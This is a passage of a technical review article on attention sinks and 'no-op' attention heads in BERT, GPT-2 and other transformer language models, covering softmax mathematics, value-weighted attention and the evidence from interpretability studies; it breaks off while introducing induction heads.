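# No-op attention in BERT and attention sinks in decoder language models

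## Softmax attention and what it means for a head to do nothing

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each of its layers contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. For every token, a head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens it can attend to, and researchers often interpret the result as showing which words are relevant to which others.

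Many heads put most of their attention on tokens that mean almost nothing. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found heads in Google's BERT model that attend mainly to separator tokens and punctuation. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied Meta's Llama 405B, a far larger model of a different design, and found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to a marker before the first word. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token still often draws attention in this way.

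Clark and colleagues guessed that a head attends to such tokens as a "no-op" (in programming, an instruction that has no effect) when its function does not apply. In 2023, while studying models that process endless streams of text, Xiao and colleagues gave the pattern its current name, the attention sink. BERT and Llama differ in size, training and reading direction, so it isn't obvious that one explanation covers both. Judging whether it does requires looking at how a head computes its output.

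### How a head computes its output

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the form of attention that BERT and the GPT models inherited. The network holds a vector $x_i$ for each token $i$. A head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query of one token and the key of another give a score,

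$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key (64 in the original model). The softmax function then turns the scores of token $i$ into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

An exponential is always positive, so every weight is above zero, and dividing the exponentials by their sum makes the weights from each token sum to one. Adding the same number to all of a token's scores leaves its weights unchanged, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores.

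The head averages the value vectors with these weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ maps the average back to the size of $x_i$:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

The layer adds this output to the vector already at that position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the residual stream. This vector is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Each head in a layer adds to it independently. (The layers also contain MLPs, small networks that work on each position separately and add their results in the same way.) A head therefore does nothing at a position when it adds a vector close to zero there.

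Elhage and colleagues also stress that which tokens a head attends to is separable from what it takes from them. Queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, while the value and output matrices determine what it takes. A plot of attention weights therefore shows where a head attends, but not how much it takes from those tokens.

### Encoders, decoders and their special tokens

The original transformer had an encoder, which read the source sentence with every token free to attend to every other, and a decoder, which wrote the translation from left to right. Most later models kept only one of the two. BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented as a tool for analysing text, is an encoder, while the GPT and Llama models are decoders. Devlin and colleagues built the base version of BERT, with 12 layers of 12 heads, to match the size of OpenAI's first GPT, and they describe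 the two architectures as nearly identical apart from the attention masking.

The causal mask lets each token in a decoder attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Before the softmax, the model sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, the weights on those tokens are zero, and the remaining weights still sum to one.

The mask in a decoder lets every later token attend to the first token, but the first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly one. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's vector in every layer therefore depends only on the token itself. No position in BERT has this property.

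Both families add special tokens to the text. Every BERT input begins with [CLS], whose final vector is used to classify the whole input, and ends with [SEP], which also separates the two texts when the input contains a pair. BERT's training hides random words for the model to guess but never hides these two tokens. Decoders often put a BOS (beginning of sequence) token in front of the text, but a sink can appear without one. Developers commonly join training documents end to end and cut the result into chunks of equal length, so a chunk can start in the middle of a sentence. Gu and colleagues report that whatever token comes first can draw the attention.

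### Two ways to write almost nothing

A softmax head cannot attend to nothing, because its attention weights sum to one. Its output is always a weighted average of value vectors, which is near zero only if the vectors cancel or the weight falls on tokens whose value vectors are tiny.

Averaging many unrelated value vectors partly cancels them. An even average of $n$ independent vectors of equal length has about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of that length, or 9% at 128 tokens. But the values in a trained head are usually related, and averaging preserves any component they share.

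Once the weight is concentrated on one token, cancellation stops being an option. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, put a bound on this. Let a token $s$ receive at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, let the head's output be no longer than $\delta$, and let $V_{\max}$ be the length of the longest value vector (all lengths taken after the output matrix). The other tokens together can contribute at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$, so they can't offset more than that, and it follows that

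$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If a sink receives 99% of a head's attention, the longest value vector has length 1, and the head's output is no longer than 0.01, then the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 0.02. A head that attends almost entirely to one token and adds almost nothing must therefore have a value vector close to zero at that token.

The bound does not determine which route training finds. Fesser and colleagues trained a single head on random vectors. The target output was zero for vectors on one side of a fixed direction and a copy of the input for the rest, so a head that always output zero would fail. In every run they tested, the head learned to attend from the vectors with a target of zero to one token with a value vector near zero, rather than spreading its weight and relying on cancellation. This is a toy task, but a similar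 arrangement appears in real models. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) examined a BERT head that gives nearly all its weight to [SEP], full stops and commas, and found small value vectors at exactly those tokens.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* that a head can also produce a near-zero output by dividing its attention among several tokens with near-zero values, rather than focusing on one.

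### How large a score a sink needs

Concentrating the weight has a price, which a simplified case makes visible. Suppose that for some query one token scores $s$ and each of the other $n-1$ tokens scores 0. The weight on the high-scoring token is

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + n - 1}$$

Solving for $s$ gives the lead that the token needs over all the others.

| Share on one token | Lead needed, 128 tokens | Lead needed, 4,096 tokens |
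|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| 99% | 9.4 | 12.9 |
| 99.9% | 11.8 | 15.2 |

Each doubling of the text length adds about 0.7 to the required lead. At high shares, cutting the remaining attention to a tenth adds about 2.3, and each further tenfold cut adds the same amount again. Bondarenko and colleagues observe that an attention weight of exactly zero would require an infinite gap between scores, and they argue that training therefore keeps widening the gap for as long as it continues.

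A strong sink is harder to produce in a longer text. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that if scores stay between fixed limits, every attention weight must shrink roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as the text grows. They also measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in the heads of two Google models, using one code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average gap was 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. By the formula above, a gap of that size allows at most 7 or 8% of the attention on any one token. Some heads had much larger gaps, up to 14.8 in Gemma 2B, which allows a share of more than 99%, and up to 32.7 in Gemma 7B. A strong sink in a long text therefore requires a gap far above the average for these models.

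### A pattern and a function

"Sink" describes an attention pattern and "no-op" describes a head's function, though the terms are often used as if they meant the same thing. An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention whatever its content. Fesser and colleagues deliberately define it this way to avoid assuming a mechanism. A head performs a no-op when its output is so small, or so constant, that it leaves the computation nearly unchanged. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) also defines inactivity by a head's effect. It calls a head active at a given token if it contributes significantly to the residual stream and dormant if it contributes little, so one head can be both at different tokens in the same sentence.

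A head's output can be constant across all positions and texts, or only across the positions within a text. In the first case, the output contains no information about the input, and later layers can adjust to it during training. In the second case, the vector changes from text to text, so it can carry information about the text. Fesser and colleagues call this a broadcast. The sink has a value vector of ordinary length, and every token that attends to it receives a copy. A broadcast looks the same as a no-op on a plot of attention weights.

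So a sink can exist without a no-op. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) gives punctuation as a likely example in language models, since a comma can gather information from the words before it. To identify a no-op, the paper recommends looking for a high attention weight together with a short value vector. Multiplying the weight by the vector's length gives the value-weighted attention, which measures how much each token contributes to the head's output.

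A head can also be inactive without attending heavily to the first token. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 criteria for identifying inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and measured the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On average, they could zero more than 12% of the heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. The norm of a head's output vector was the most reliable sign of inactivity. Heavy attention to the first token was less reliable and missed more than 7% of the inactive heads on average.

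Still, the overlap is large. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing heads one at a time from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models, also using MMLU as the test. The heads with the highest attention to BOS consistently mattered least. This fits the no-op reading, but removing a single head can miss a function that several heads share, and a multiple-choice exam tests only part of what a model does.

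Some definitions of an attention sink include its function. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, requires a sink token to carry little information as well as receive high attention, so a broadcast from an informative token would not count. This definition assumes an answer to the question of what sinks do, which is still open. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (September 2026) cites one study that treats the sink as a null position and another that treats it as a staging area for information the model collects later.

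### Counting sinks

The usual measure for decoders comes from Gu and colleagues. For each head, take the average attention that the tokens of a text give to the first token, and count the heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h} \mathbf{1}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a^{(\ell,h)}_{i1} > \epsilon\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads per layer and $T$ the number of tokens. The bold 1 equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, Gu and colleagues found sink rates of 77% for GPT2-XL, 92% for Llama 2 7B, 97% for Mistral 7B and 99% for Llama 3 8B.

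They acknowledge that no principle singles out 0.3. They wanted a strict threshold that depended little on text length, because the measured rate tends to fall as texts get longer, as the worked example suggests. For fair comparisons they fix the length, for instance to 64 tokens. The threshold also matters for the no-op question, because a head with an average of 0.31 counts just as much as one with 0.99, even though the first gives more than two thirds of its attention to other tokens and may be moving a good deal of information.

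Other studies identify sinks differently. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports scores for the Qwen3-4B model at thresholds of both 0.3 and 0.4. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) requires a token's average attention to exceed that of the other tokens by a set margin. Su and colleagues require the total attention a token receives to be a large multiple of the mean, such as 1,000. The attention weights from each token sum to 1, so the mean total is always 1, and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the text. With a multiple of 1,000, a 64-token text can't contain a sink, while in a 4,096-token text an average weight of 0.25 is enough.

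The sink rate also measures only attention to the first position, so a BERT head that put nine tenths of its attention on [SEP] would count as having no sink.

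## BERT: attention to [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation

Clark and colleagues recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads in BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia passages. Each input held two consecutive paragraphs, at most 128 tokens in total, formatted as in BERT's training but with no words masked.

In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. [SEP] occurs twice in an input, so it would get 1/64 of the attention if attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens. It received over 30 times that share. Heads in the early layers often attended to [CLS], heads in the middle layers to [SEP], and heads in the deepest layers to periods and commas. Many individual heads gave these tokens more than half of their attention.

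Four other heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. Most of these heads were in the lower half of the network. Some heads in the lowest layers spread their attention widely, typically giving at most 10% to any single word.

The uncased version of BERT, which ignores capital letters, had a similar tendency to attend to special tokens. Clark and colleagues took this as a sign that the tendency has a systematic cause and isn't an accident of one training run. That seems right, but the two versions share their architecture and input format, so comparing them can't show which of these is responsible.

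They also suggest that these tokens draw attention because they are reliably available when a head has nothing more relevant to attend to. [CLS] and [SEP] appear in every input and are never masked during BERT's training, while periods and commas are the most common tokens except for "the". Frequency can't be the whole reason, since "the" is more common than either punctuation mark and isn't among the tokens they single out.

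### Whether [SEP] gathers information

[SEP] might receive heavy attention because it collects a summary of its paragraph, which attention heads then pass to other positions. If so, the attention would carry useful information and would not be a no-op.

Clark and colleagues came to doubt that [SEP] gathers a summary of the paragraph. To build one, heads would have to attend from [SEP] to words throughout the paragraph, but more than 90% of the attention from [SEP] went to that token itself and the other [SEP].

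BERT does have a token that gathers information, [CLS]. BERT is trained in part to predict whether the second text follows the first in the source, and it makes this prediction from the final vector of [CLS]. In the last layer, attention from [CLS] has an average entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as attention spread evenly over about 49 tokens. Attention from [SEP], which no training task uses to make a prediction, is much narrower.

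Still, the 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures attention weights but not value vectors. Suppose the value vectors at the two [SEP] tokens have length 0.1 and those at the words have length 1. An attention weight of 0.9 on the [SEP] tokens then contributes at most 0.09 to the output, while the remaining 0.1 can contribute up to 0.1 from the words. So [SEP] could take most of its new information from the paragraph while attending almost entirely to the [SEP] tokens. It could also have gathered a summary of the paragraph in the first few layers, before it received heavy attention, and the residual stream would have carried that summary to later layers.

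It matters more how much the other tokens take from [SEP]. If they take almost nothing, it makes little difference what [SEP] has collected.

### A head with a known job

The most intuitive part of the no-op argument concerns a head with an identifiable function, head 10 in layer 8, which links direct objects to their verbs. Clark and colleagues tested every head on newspaper sentences with annotated grammar, checking whether the word it attended to most was the grammatically related one. From a direct object, this head attended most to the correct verb in 86.8% of cases. The best fixed rule, always guessing the word two places back, was right in 40.0%.

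Words that aren't nouns can't be direct objects, and the same head mostly attends to [SEP] from these words. The head seems to attend to [SEP] by default when the current word isn't a direct object. Clark and colleagues report the same pattern in other heads with specific functions, and this observation led them to propose the no-op interpretation.

"What Does BERT Look At?" left out [CLS] and [SEP] when scoring the heads, which might have hidden cases where an object attended more to [SEP] than to its verb. But the paper reports that including them made little difference to the accuracy of most heads. If that is also true of the head that links objects to verbs, its attention does move from [SEP] to the verb when there is an object.

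The evidence is thin in other respects. Clark and colleagues inspected plotted examples but don't report how often the head attends to [SEP] when its function doesn't apply. Subject nouns would be a sharper test than verbs or adjectives, because they resemble objects but aren't the object of a verb. Clark and colleagues also found interpretable behaviour in only some of the heads. The functions of the other heads are unknown, so nobody can check whether those heads attend to [SEP] when their functions don't apply.

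### What a small gradient shows

To look for evidence across all the heads, Clark and colleagues then computed the gradient of BERT's loss on guessing hidden words with respect to each attention weight. This gradient measures how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes heavy, the gradient for [SEP] becomes very small. They concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] doesn't substantially change BERT's output, as one would expect of a no-op.

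That conclusion goes a little too far, because the weights must sum to one. Let $f_j = W_O v_j$ be the value vector of token $j$ after the output matrix, so that the head's output at token $i$ is $\sum_j a_{ij} f_j$. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to that output. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}} = g_i \cdot f_j$$

This derivative treats one weight as if it could change while all the others stayed the same. In the running model, any attention that leaves [SEP] has to go to another token. If a small share $\delta$ moves from [SEP] to token $k$, the loss changes by about

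$$\Delta L \approx \delta \, g_i \cdot (f_k - f_{\text{SEP}})$$

When the gradient for [SEP] is close to zero, nearly all of this change comes from the other token. If $g_i \cdot f_{\text{SEP}}$ is 0.01 and $g_i \cdot f_k$ is 1, moving a tenth of the attention from [SEP] to $k$ changes the loss by about 0.099. If the head instead moved that tenth to a token whose gradient is also close to zero, the loss would barely change.

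A small gradient therefore shows that what the head takes from [SEP] has little effect on the loss, but not that the head could work without [SEP]. If [SEP] serves as a no-op, forcing the head to attend elsewhere should harm the model, because the head would add information that it had been keeping out. Clark and colleagues didn't test this. A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes, and removing [SEP] would redirect more than half of the attention in the middle layers.

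They did avoid one trap. Training adjusts the scores that go into the softmax, so the gradient with respect to a score might seem the more natural measure. With only [SEP] and one other token $k$, and a weight $a$ on [SEP], that gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{\text{SEP}}} = a(1-a)\, g_i \cdot (f_{\text{SEP}} - f_k)$$

The factor $a(1-a)$ is 0.25 when [SEP] gets half of the head's attention and about 0.01 when it gets 99%. Gradients with respect to the attention scores would therefore be small for almost any token that gets nearly all of a head's attention, however useful that token was. Gradients with respect to the attention weights don't contain this factor.

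The product $g_i \cdot f_{\text{SEP}}$ can be small because the vector from [SEP] is short, or because it is long but points in a direction that hardly affects the loss. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the vectors.

### How much heads take from [SEP]

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made that measurement. They used 992 of the Wikipedia inputs that Clark and colleagues had prepared and ran them through uncased BERT-base. Instead of the weight alone, they propose measuring

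$$\|a_{ij} f_j\| = a_{ij}\,\|f_j\|$$

where $f_j$ is again the value vector after the output matrix. This is the value-weighted attention.

The two measures can rank tokens in opposite orders. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.95 on a token whose vector has length 0.1 and a weight of 0.05 on a token whose vector has length 5. The weighted vectors have lengths 0.095 and 0.25, so the second token contributes more than twice as much as the first, even though it gets only a twentieth of the attention. The head's output has a length of at most 0.345, compared with 5 if the head had attended only to the second token.

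[CLS], [SEP], periods and commas dominated BERT's attention weights, as Clark and colleagues had found, but the contributions of all these tokens were generally small when measured by value-weighted attention. To test whether the heavily attended tokens also had short vectors, Kobayashi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between weight and vector length for each type of token. A correlation of −1 would mean that the vector always got shorter as the weight rose.

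| Token type | Correlation between attention weight and vector length |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Periods and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The heads that attend most to [SEP] tend to be the ones in which its vector is shortest. This relation is almost absent for ordinary words. Kobayashi and colleagues consider this support for the no-op interpretation. The case is good for [SEP] but weaker for [CLS] and punctuation, where the correlation is modest and some heads may well be taking information from the tokens they attend to.

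When [SEP] has an attention weight of 0.95, the other tokens together can contribute more than [SEP] only if its vector is less than about a nineteenth as long as theirs. Vector lengths within a head usually vary much less than that, with a standard deviation that averaged 22% of the mean. The [SEP] vector must therefore be unusually short in any head that attends to it so heavily but gets so little output from it. Bondarenko and colleagues examined one such head, and they connect heads of this kind to extreme activation values in BERT.

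These measurements also explain the small gradients. The derivative of a head's output with respect to an attention weight is $f_j$, so a short $f_j$ at [SEP] makes the gradient small whatever the loss is. Kobayashi and colleagues give this explanation for the earlier result. The two findings are therefore not fully independent, since both depend largely on the length of the same vector.

The short value vectors of [SEP] are better evidence about whether it gathers information than the attention from [SEP]. Even if the token holds a summary of its paragraph, the heads that attend to it receive little of that summary. The short vectors also count against the idea that [SEP] broadcasts information to other tokens, which would need a value vector of ordinary length.

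A short vector can still matter if later layers are sensitive to its direction, and small contributions from several heads can add up if they point the same way. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the trained model without removing or lengthening any vectors, so they showed that [SEP] contributes little to the heads' outputs, but not how BERT would behave if it contributed more.

Common words also tend to have short vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked every word by how often it occurs in BERT's training data and found a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector length, meaning that rarer words tend to have longer vectors. The correlation was still 0.69 without special tokens, periods and commas. Frequency rank and attention weight were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. BERT apparently takes less from common words in general, so a head could attend to many tokens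 with fairly short vectors, and why it attends to [SEP] in particular remains to be explained.

### Fine-tuned BERT and disabled heads

Developers usually trained BERT further on a particular task before using it, and this fine-tuning might have turned the attention to special tokens into something more useful. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, studied uncased BERT-base after fine-tuning on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

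For "Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT", Kovaleva et al. sorted about 400 attention maps by hand into five types, then trained a classifier on them to label many more. In a "vertical" map, every token attends to the same one or two tokens, which show up as dark columns. These maps made up 30% of the hand-labelled sample. The most varied type, which could in principle reflect the grammar or meaning of a sentence, made up between 32% and 61% of maps, depending on the task.

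Kovaleva and colleagues expected some of the columns to fall on nouns, verbs, negations or other words that mattered for the task. A few heads did attend to such words more than before fine-tuning, but the weights were negligible compared with those on [CLS] and [SEP]. Early layers favoured [CLS] and later layers favoured [SEP] in all seven tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that the pattern comes from pretraining because the columns looked similar across tasks.

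They assumed that attention to special tokens is important for reasoning across two sentences, which is a different view from the no-op account. They didn't test it, and one of their tasks fits it poorly. In SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the input has only one sentence and one [SEP], yet the weight on [SEP] was higher than in the other tasks. They put the higher weight down to there being one [SEP] instead of two. That may be so, but the attention is plainly there without a second sentence to compare. (BERT might simply have kept a habit it acquired on pairs of texts, so the assumption could still hold for pretraining.)

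Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled heads one at a time and measured the effect on each task. In every task, disabling certain heads improved performance. The gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 percentage points on a sentence-similarity task to 1.2 on a paraphrase task. Disabling all 12 heads of the first layer raised the score on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, by 3.2 points. On two larger tasks, disabling a layer could lower the score by up to 0.2 points.

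"Disabling" a head here means giving every token an equal weight of $1/L$, where $L$ is the length of the input. A head that attended almost only to [SEP] had been adding very little, but under equal weights it adds the average of all the value vectors, which can be sizeable if those vectors have a component in common. The intervention therefore replaces the head's no-op with an output at every position, so we can't conclude from it that these heads were doing nothing.

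For the same reason, the experiment comes closer than the gradients to testing what happens when a head can't rest on [SEP]. BERT seems to tolerate the change well, at least for one head or one layer at a time. This is mild evidence that a fine-tuned model doesn't depend on any single head being able to rest on [SEP]. The evidence would be stronger if Kovaleva and colleagues had reported the results separately for heads with vertical maps, because the heads that could be changed without harm may have been of any type.

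The gains call for some caution because RTE has fewer than 1,000 validation examples, so 3.2 points is about 30 answers at most. The largest gains are also the best of 144 heads or 12 layers, chosen using the same examples that measured them, and some gains would appear by chance. Setting a head's output to zero, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did in decoders, is a cleaner test of whether the head is idle.

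### BERT trained on Java

Attention to [SEP] seems to depend on the training text, so softmax alone probably doesn't produce it. Sharma, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained BERT-base from scratch on Java code, with the same architecture and training tasks as the English model. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* reports average attention of 0 to 0.10 on [CLS] and [SEP] for this model, compared with 0 to 0.6 for the English one.

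Most of the attention went to identifiers, such as the names of classes and variables, and to separators, such as semicolons and braces. Identifiers received 30% to 45% of the attention in most layers, and separators received the most in the last layer. Sharma and colleagues point out that both are very frequent in code. When they represented a piece of code by its identifiers instead of by [CLS], the model got better at recognising code fragments with the same function.

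Taken at face value, the result means that heavy attention to special tokens isn't a necessary consequence of BERT's design. It is weaker evidence against the no-op account, since a head can use a semicolon as a no-op target just as it can use [SEP]. The deepest layers of the English model already attend heavily to periods and commas. Testing whether separators serve this purpose in Java would require measuring the value vectors, which Sharma and colleagues didn't do. Identifiers seem unlikely to serve it, because they carry much of a program's meaning.

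The comparison is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues divided the attention to each special token by the number of times the token occurs, while the English figures count the total for both [SEP] tokens. Halving 0.6 gives 0.3, which is still well above 0.10, so this alone wouldn't remove the difference. But the figures for identifiers can't be averages per occurrence, because a fragment with ten identifiers would then give them at least 300% of its attention. The figures for special tokens and for identifiers probably come from different calculations, and the gap between them may be smaller than it appears.

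Sharma and colleagues also trained the Java model on far less data, about 165,000 code records with the comments removed, whereas BERT was trained on 3.3 billion tokens of English. The models therefore differ in both language and amount of training, and either difference might weaken the attention to [SEP].

### Later encoders

The 2019 and 2020 studies all examined the 2018 BERT-base model, so their figures may not hold for other encoders, though the general pattern does recur. In an appendix to *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao and colleagues (2023) plotted the attention of uncased BERT-base on one sentence and found a sink on [SEP] in most layers. They treat it as the same phenomenon as the sinks in decoders. Su and colleagues describe strong attention to special tokens in BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, and connect it with the no-op theory,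 relying mainly on the early studies.

*DeBERTa* (2020), which introduced an encoder that represents content and position by separate vectors, compares the model's last-layer attention maps with RoBERTa's on a few example sentences. RoBERTa's maps have columns, where many tokens attend to the same token, on punctuation and on common words such as "a" and "the". Clark and colleagues hadn't singled out such words in BERT. DeBERTa's maps have a single column, on [CLS]. These are only a few plots from one layer, but they suggest that an encoder's preference for [SEP] in particular depends on details of its design.

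Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, again found the shift with depth in both BERT and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa. Early layers attend to the first token, and deeper layers increasingly attend to the last. Their explanation, which doesn't involve a no-op, is that these tokens serve as fixed reference points that the model uses to keep track of how its other vectors relate to each other. They argue that encoders use both ends of the text because they learn a separate vector for each position.

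In Ruscio and colleagues' account, each token adds the reference token's value vector, scaled by the attention weight, and orients itself by the result. This is hard to reconcile with Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements in BERT, because [SEP]'s value vector is very short and gives tokens little to orient by. Ruscio and colleagues also cite the damage from removing sinks as support. The no-op account predicts the same damage, because the attention then has to go to other tokens, so this observation doesn't favour either account.

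This pattern can cause problems in applications. Many systems use the final vector of [CLS] as a summary of a sentence, for instance to find sentences with similar meanings. *JTCSE* (2025) reports that the deeper layers of BERT-like models attend to [SEP] or the final punctuation mark, which leaves less attention for [CLS] and harms these summaries. To counter this, it pairs two encoders and applies the attention weights of one to the value vectors of the other.

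Encoder-decoder translation models show related sinks. In a German-to-English model, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the end-of-sentence token received heavy attention but had short vectors. Value-weighted attention also matched German words to their English translations better than the attention weights alone, reducing the error rate in the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) examines NLLB-200, a model that translates between about 200 languages, and finds sinks on language tags and punctuation. These sinks depend on the token, not its position, and punctuation marks draw attention in proportion to their frequency in the training data. In BERT, by contrast, frequency predicted the length of a word's vector but not the attention it received.

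*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) tests how far attention weights can be trusted in a more recent BERT-type encoder. It studies Laya, a model built on ModernBERT-large that chooses among answer options. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token, and the model computes the option's score from the marker. For each of the 448 heads in a fine-tuned version, the paper compares how much attention the head gave from a marker to its option's name with the effect of replacing the head's output by its average. The rank correlation was 0.01, so a head's attention to the names did not indicate whether the model's reliance on them depended on that head.

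Khan and colleagues also blocked chosen connections, as a causal mask does, so that the softmax redistributed the attention over the remaining tokens. The gradient analysis of BERT included no intervention of this kind. When they stopped the markers from attending to the text and its closing separator in all 28 layers, accuracy stayed at 90.3%. But the markers could still attend to [CLS] and to other separators, so a head that had been using the blocked separator for a no-op could have used one of those tokens instead.

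## GPT-2 and small transformers: the first token as a resting position

In April 2019, two months before Clark and colleagues published their study of BERT, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) reported a similar pattern in GPT-2, a decoder that OpenAI released that year. Vig had built a tool that plots many heads side by side. In the published plot for the input "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", many of the 36 heads put all their attention on "The".

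Vig called this a null pattern and suggested that a head produces it when the text lacks the linguistic property that the head responds to. The paper also proposed adding a dedicated null position to receive this attention. Vig wasn't sure that this would improve GPT-2's predictions, but thought it would make the attention easier to interpret. In GPT-2, attention to the word "The" couldn't be distinguished from attention that landed there by default.

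### Null attention in GPT-2

*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) reported the first measurement in June, the same month as the BERT study. Vig and Belinkov ran 10,000 Wikipedia sentences through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, like BERT-base. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token of the sentence. The sentences averaged about 28 tokens. If each token in a sentence of that length divided its attention evenly among itself and the tokens before it, the first token would receive about 14%.

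Heads varied widely around this average. Some gave the first token more than 97% of their attention, while heads in the earliest layers gave it little. Vig and Belinkov thought that tokens attend to the first token by default when nothing elsewhere is relevant, which they called "null attention". They also cited studies in which removing individual heads had little effect on a model. Vig (2019) used the term again that month in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, in a caption to plots of three heads that respond to list items, verbs and acronyms.

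Vig and Belinkov wanted to know how attention relates to grammar. Null attention interfered with this, so they excluded all attention to the first token from their analysis. When they measured how widely a head spreads its attention, they rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one and skipped any token that had given more than 90% of its attention to the first token.

Vig and Belinkov also measured what share of a head's attention comes from each part of speech. Every token's attention adds up to the same total, so this share would normally reflect only how common each part of speech is. But because they excluded attention to the first token, a token that puts 90% of its attention there contributes only the remaining 10%. The share therefore shows which parts of speech a head attends from when it attends to something other than the first token.

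In the earliest layers, the share of a head's remaining attention that came from each part of speech roughly matched how frequent that part of speech was, but in later layers it didn't. For 7 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head drew more than twice the average share of its remaining attention from that part of speech, and the ten heads that drew the most from punctuation were all in the last six layers. So how much null attention a head produces depends on the current word. This is consistent with heads attending to the first token when their function doesn't apply, but these are averages over broad classes of words and can't show that a head does anything useful when it attends elsewhere.

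The evidence from GPT-2 was otherwise more limited than the evidence from BERT. Vig and Belinkov measured only attention weights, not gradients or value vectors. Vig's April paper mentions that the tool could be extended to display value vectors. Leaving out the first token also discards any attention the first word received because it was relevant.

### QK and OV circuits

Elhage and colleagues supplied a mechanism in 2021. They studied transformers small enough to analyse almost completely, with one or two layers of attention and no MLPs, and they combined the four matrices of each head into two products:

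$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top \left(W_Q^\top W_K\right) x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, \left(W_O W_V\right) x_j$$

The first product is the core of the QK circuit, which determines which tokens a head attends to, and the second is the core of the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes. The current token's vector $x_i$ affects the output only through the attention weights. The head therefore writes the same vector from token $j$, apart from scaling, to every token that attends to $j$.

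A head's OV circuit doesn't take the current word as input, which restricts what the head can do. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that attends to an earlier "keep" and so helps predict both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". The same head must also make "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely.

The same restriction applies to doing nothing. If a head copies "keep" when it attends to it from one word, it can't attend to "keep" from another word and copy nothing. To write nothing at the second word, it has to attend elsewhere, for instance to a token with a value vector close to zero. A token that works for one word will work for all the others.

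Elhage and colleagues say that heads sometimes use certain tokens as a "default or resting position" when no token matches the pattern they respond to, and that the value vectors there are small. They say this to explain why their plots show value-weighted attention, much as Kobayashi and colleagues had measured it for BERT. A resting position almost disappears from such a plot, which makes the head's other attention easier to see but hides how often the head attends to its resting position.

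### An induction head, step by step

The clearest case in these small models is the induction head. It searches the text for an earlier copy of the current token and, if it finds one, copies the token that came after it. Elhage and colleagues write that if there is no earlier copy, the head attends to the first token and does nothing. In their models, the first token is always a special token, called START below.

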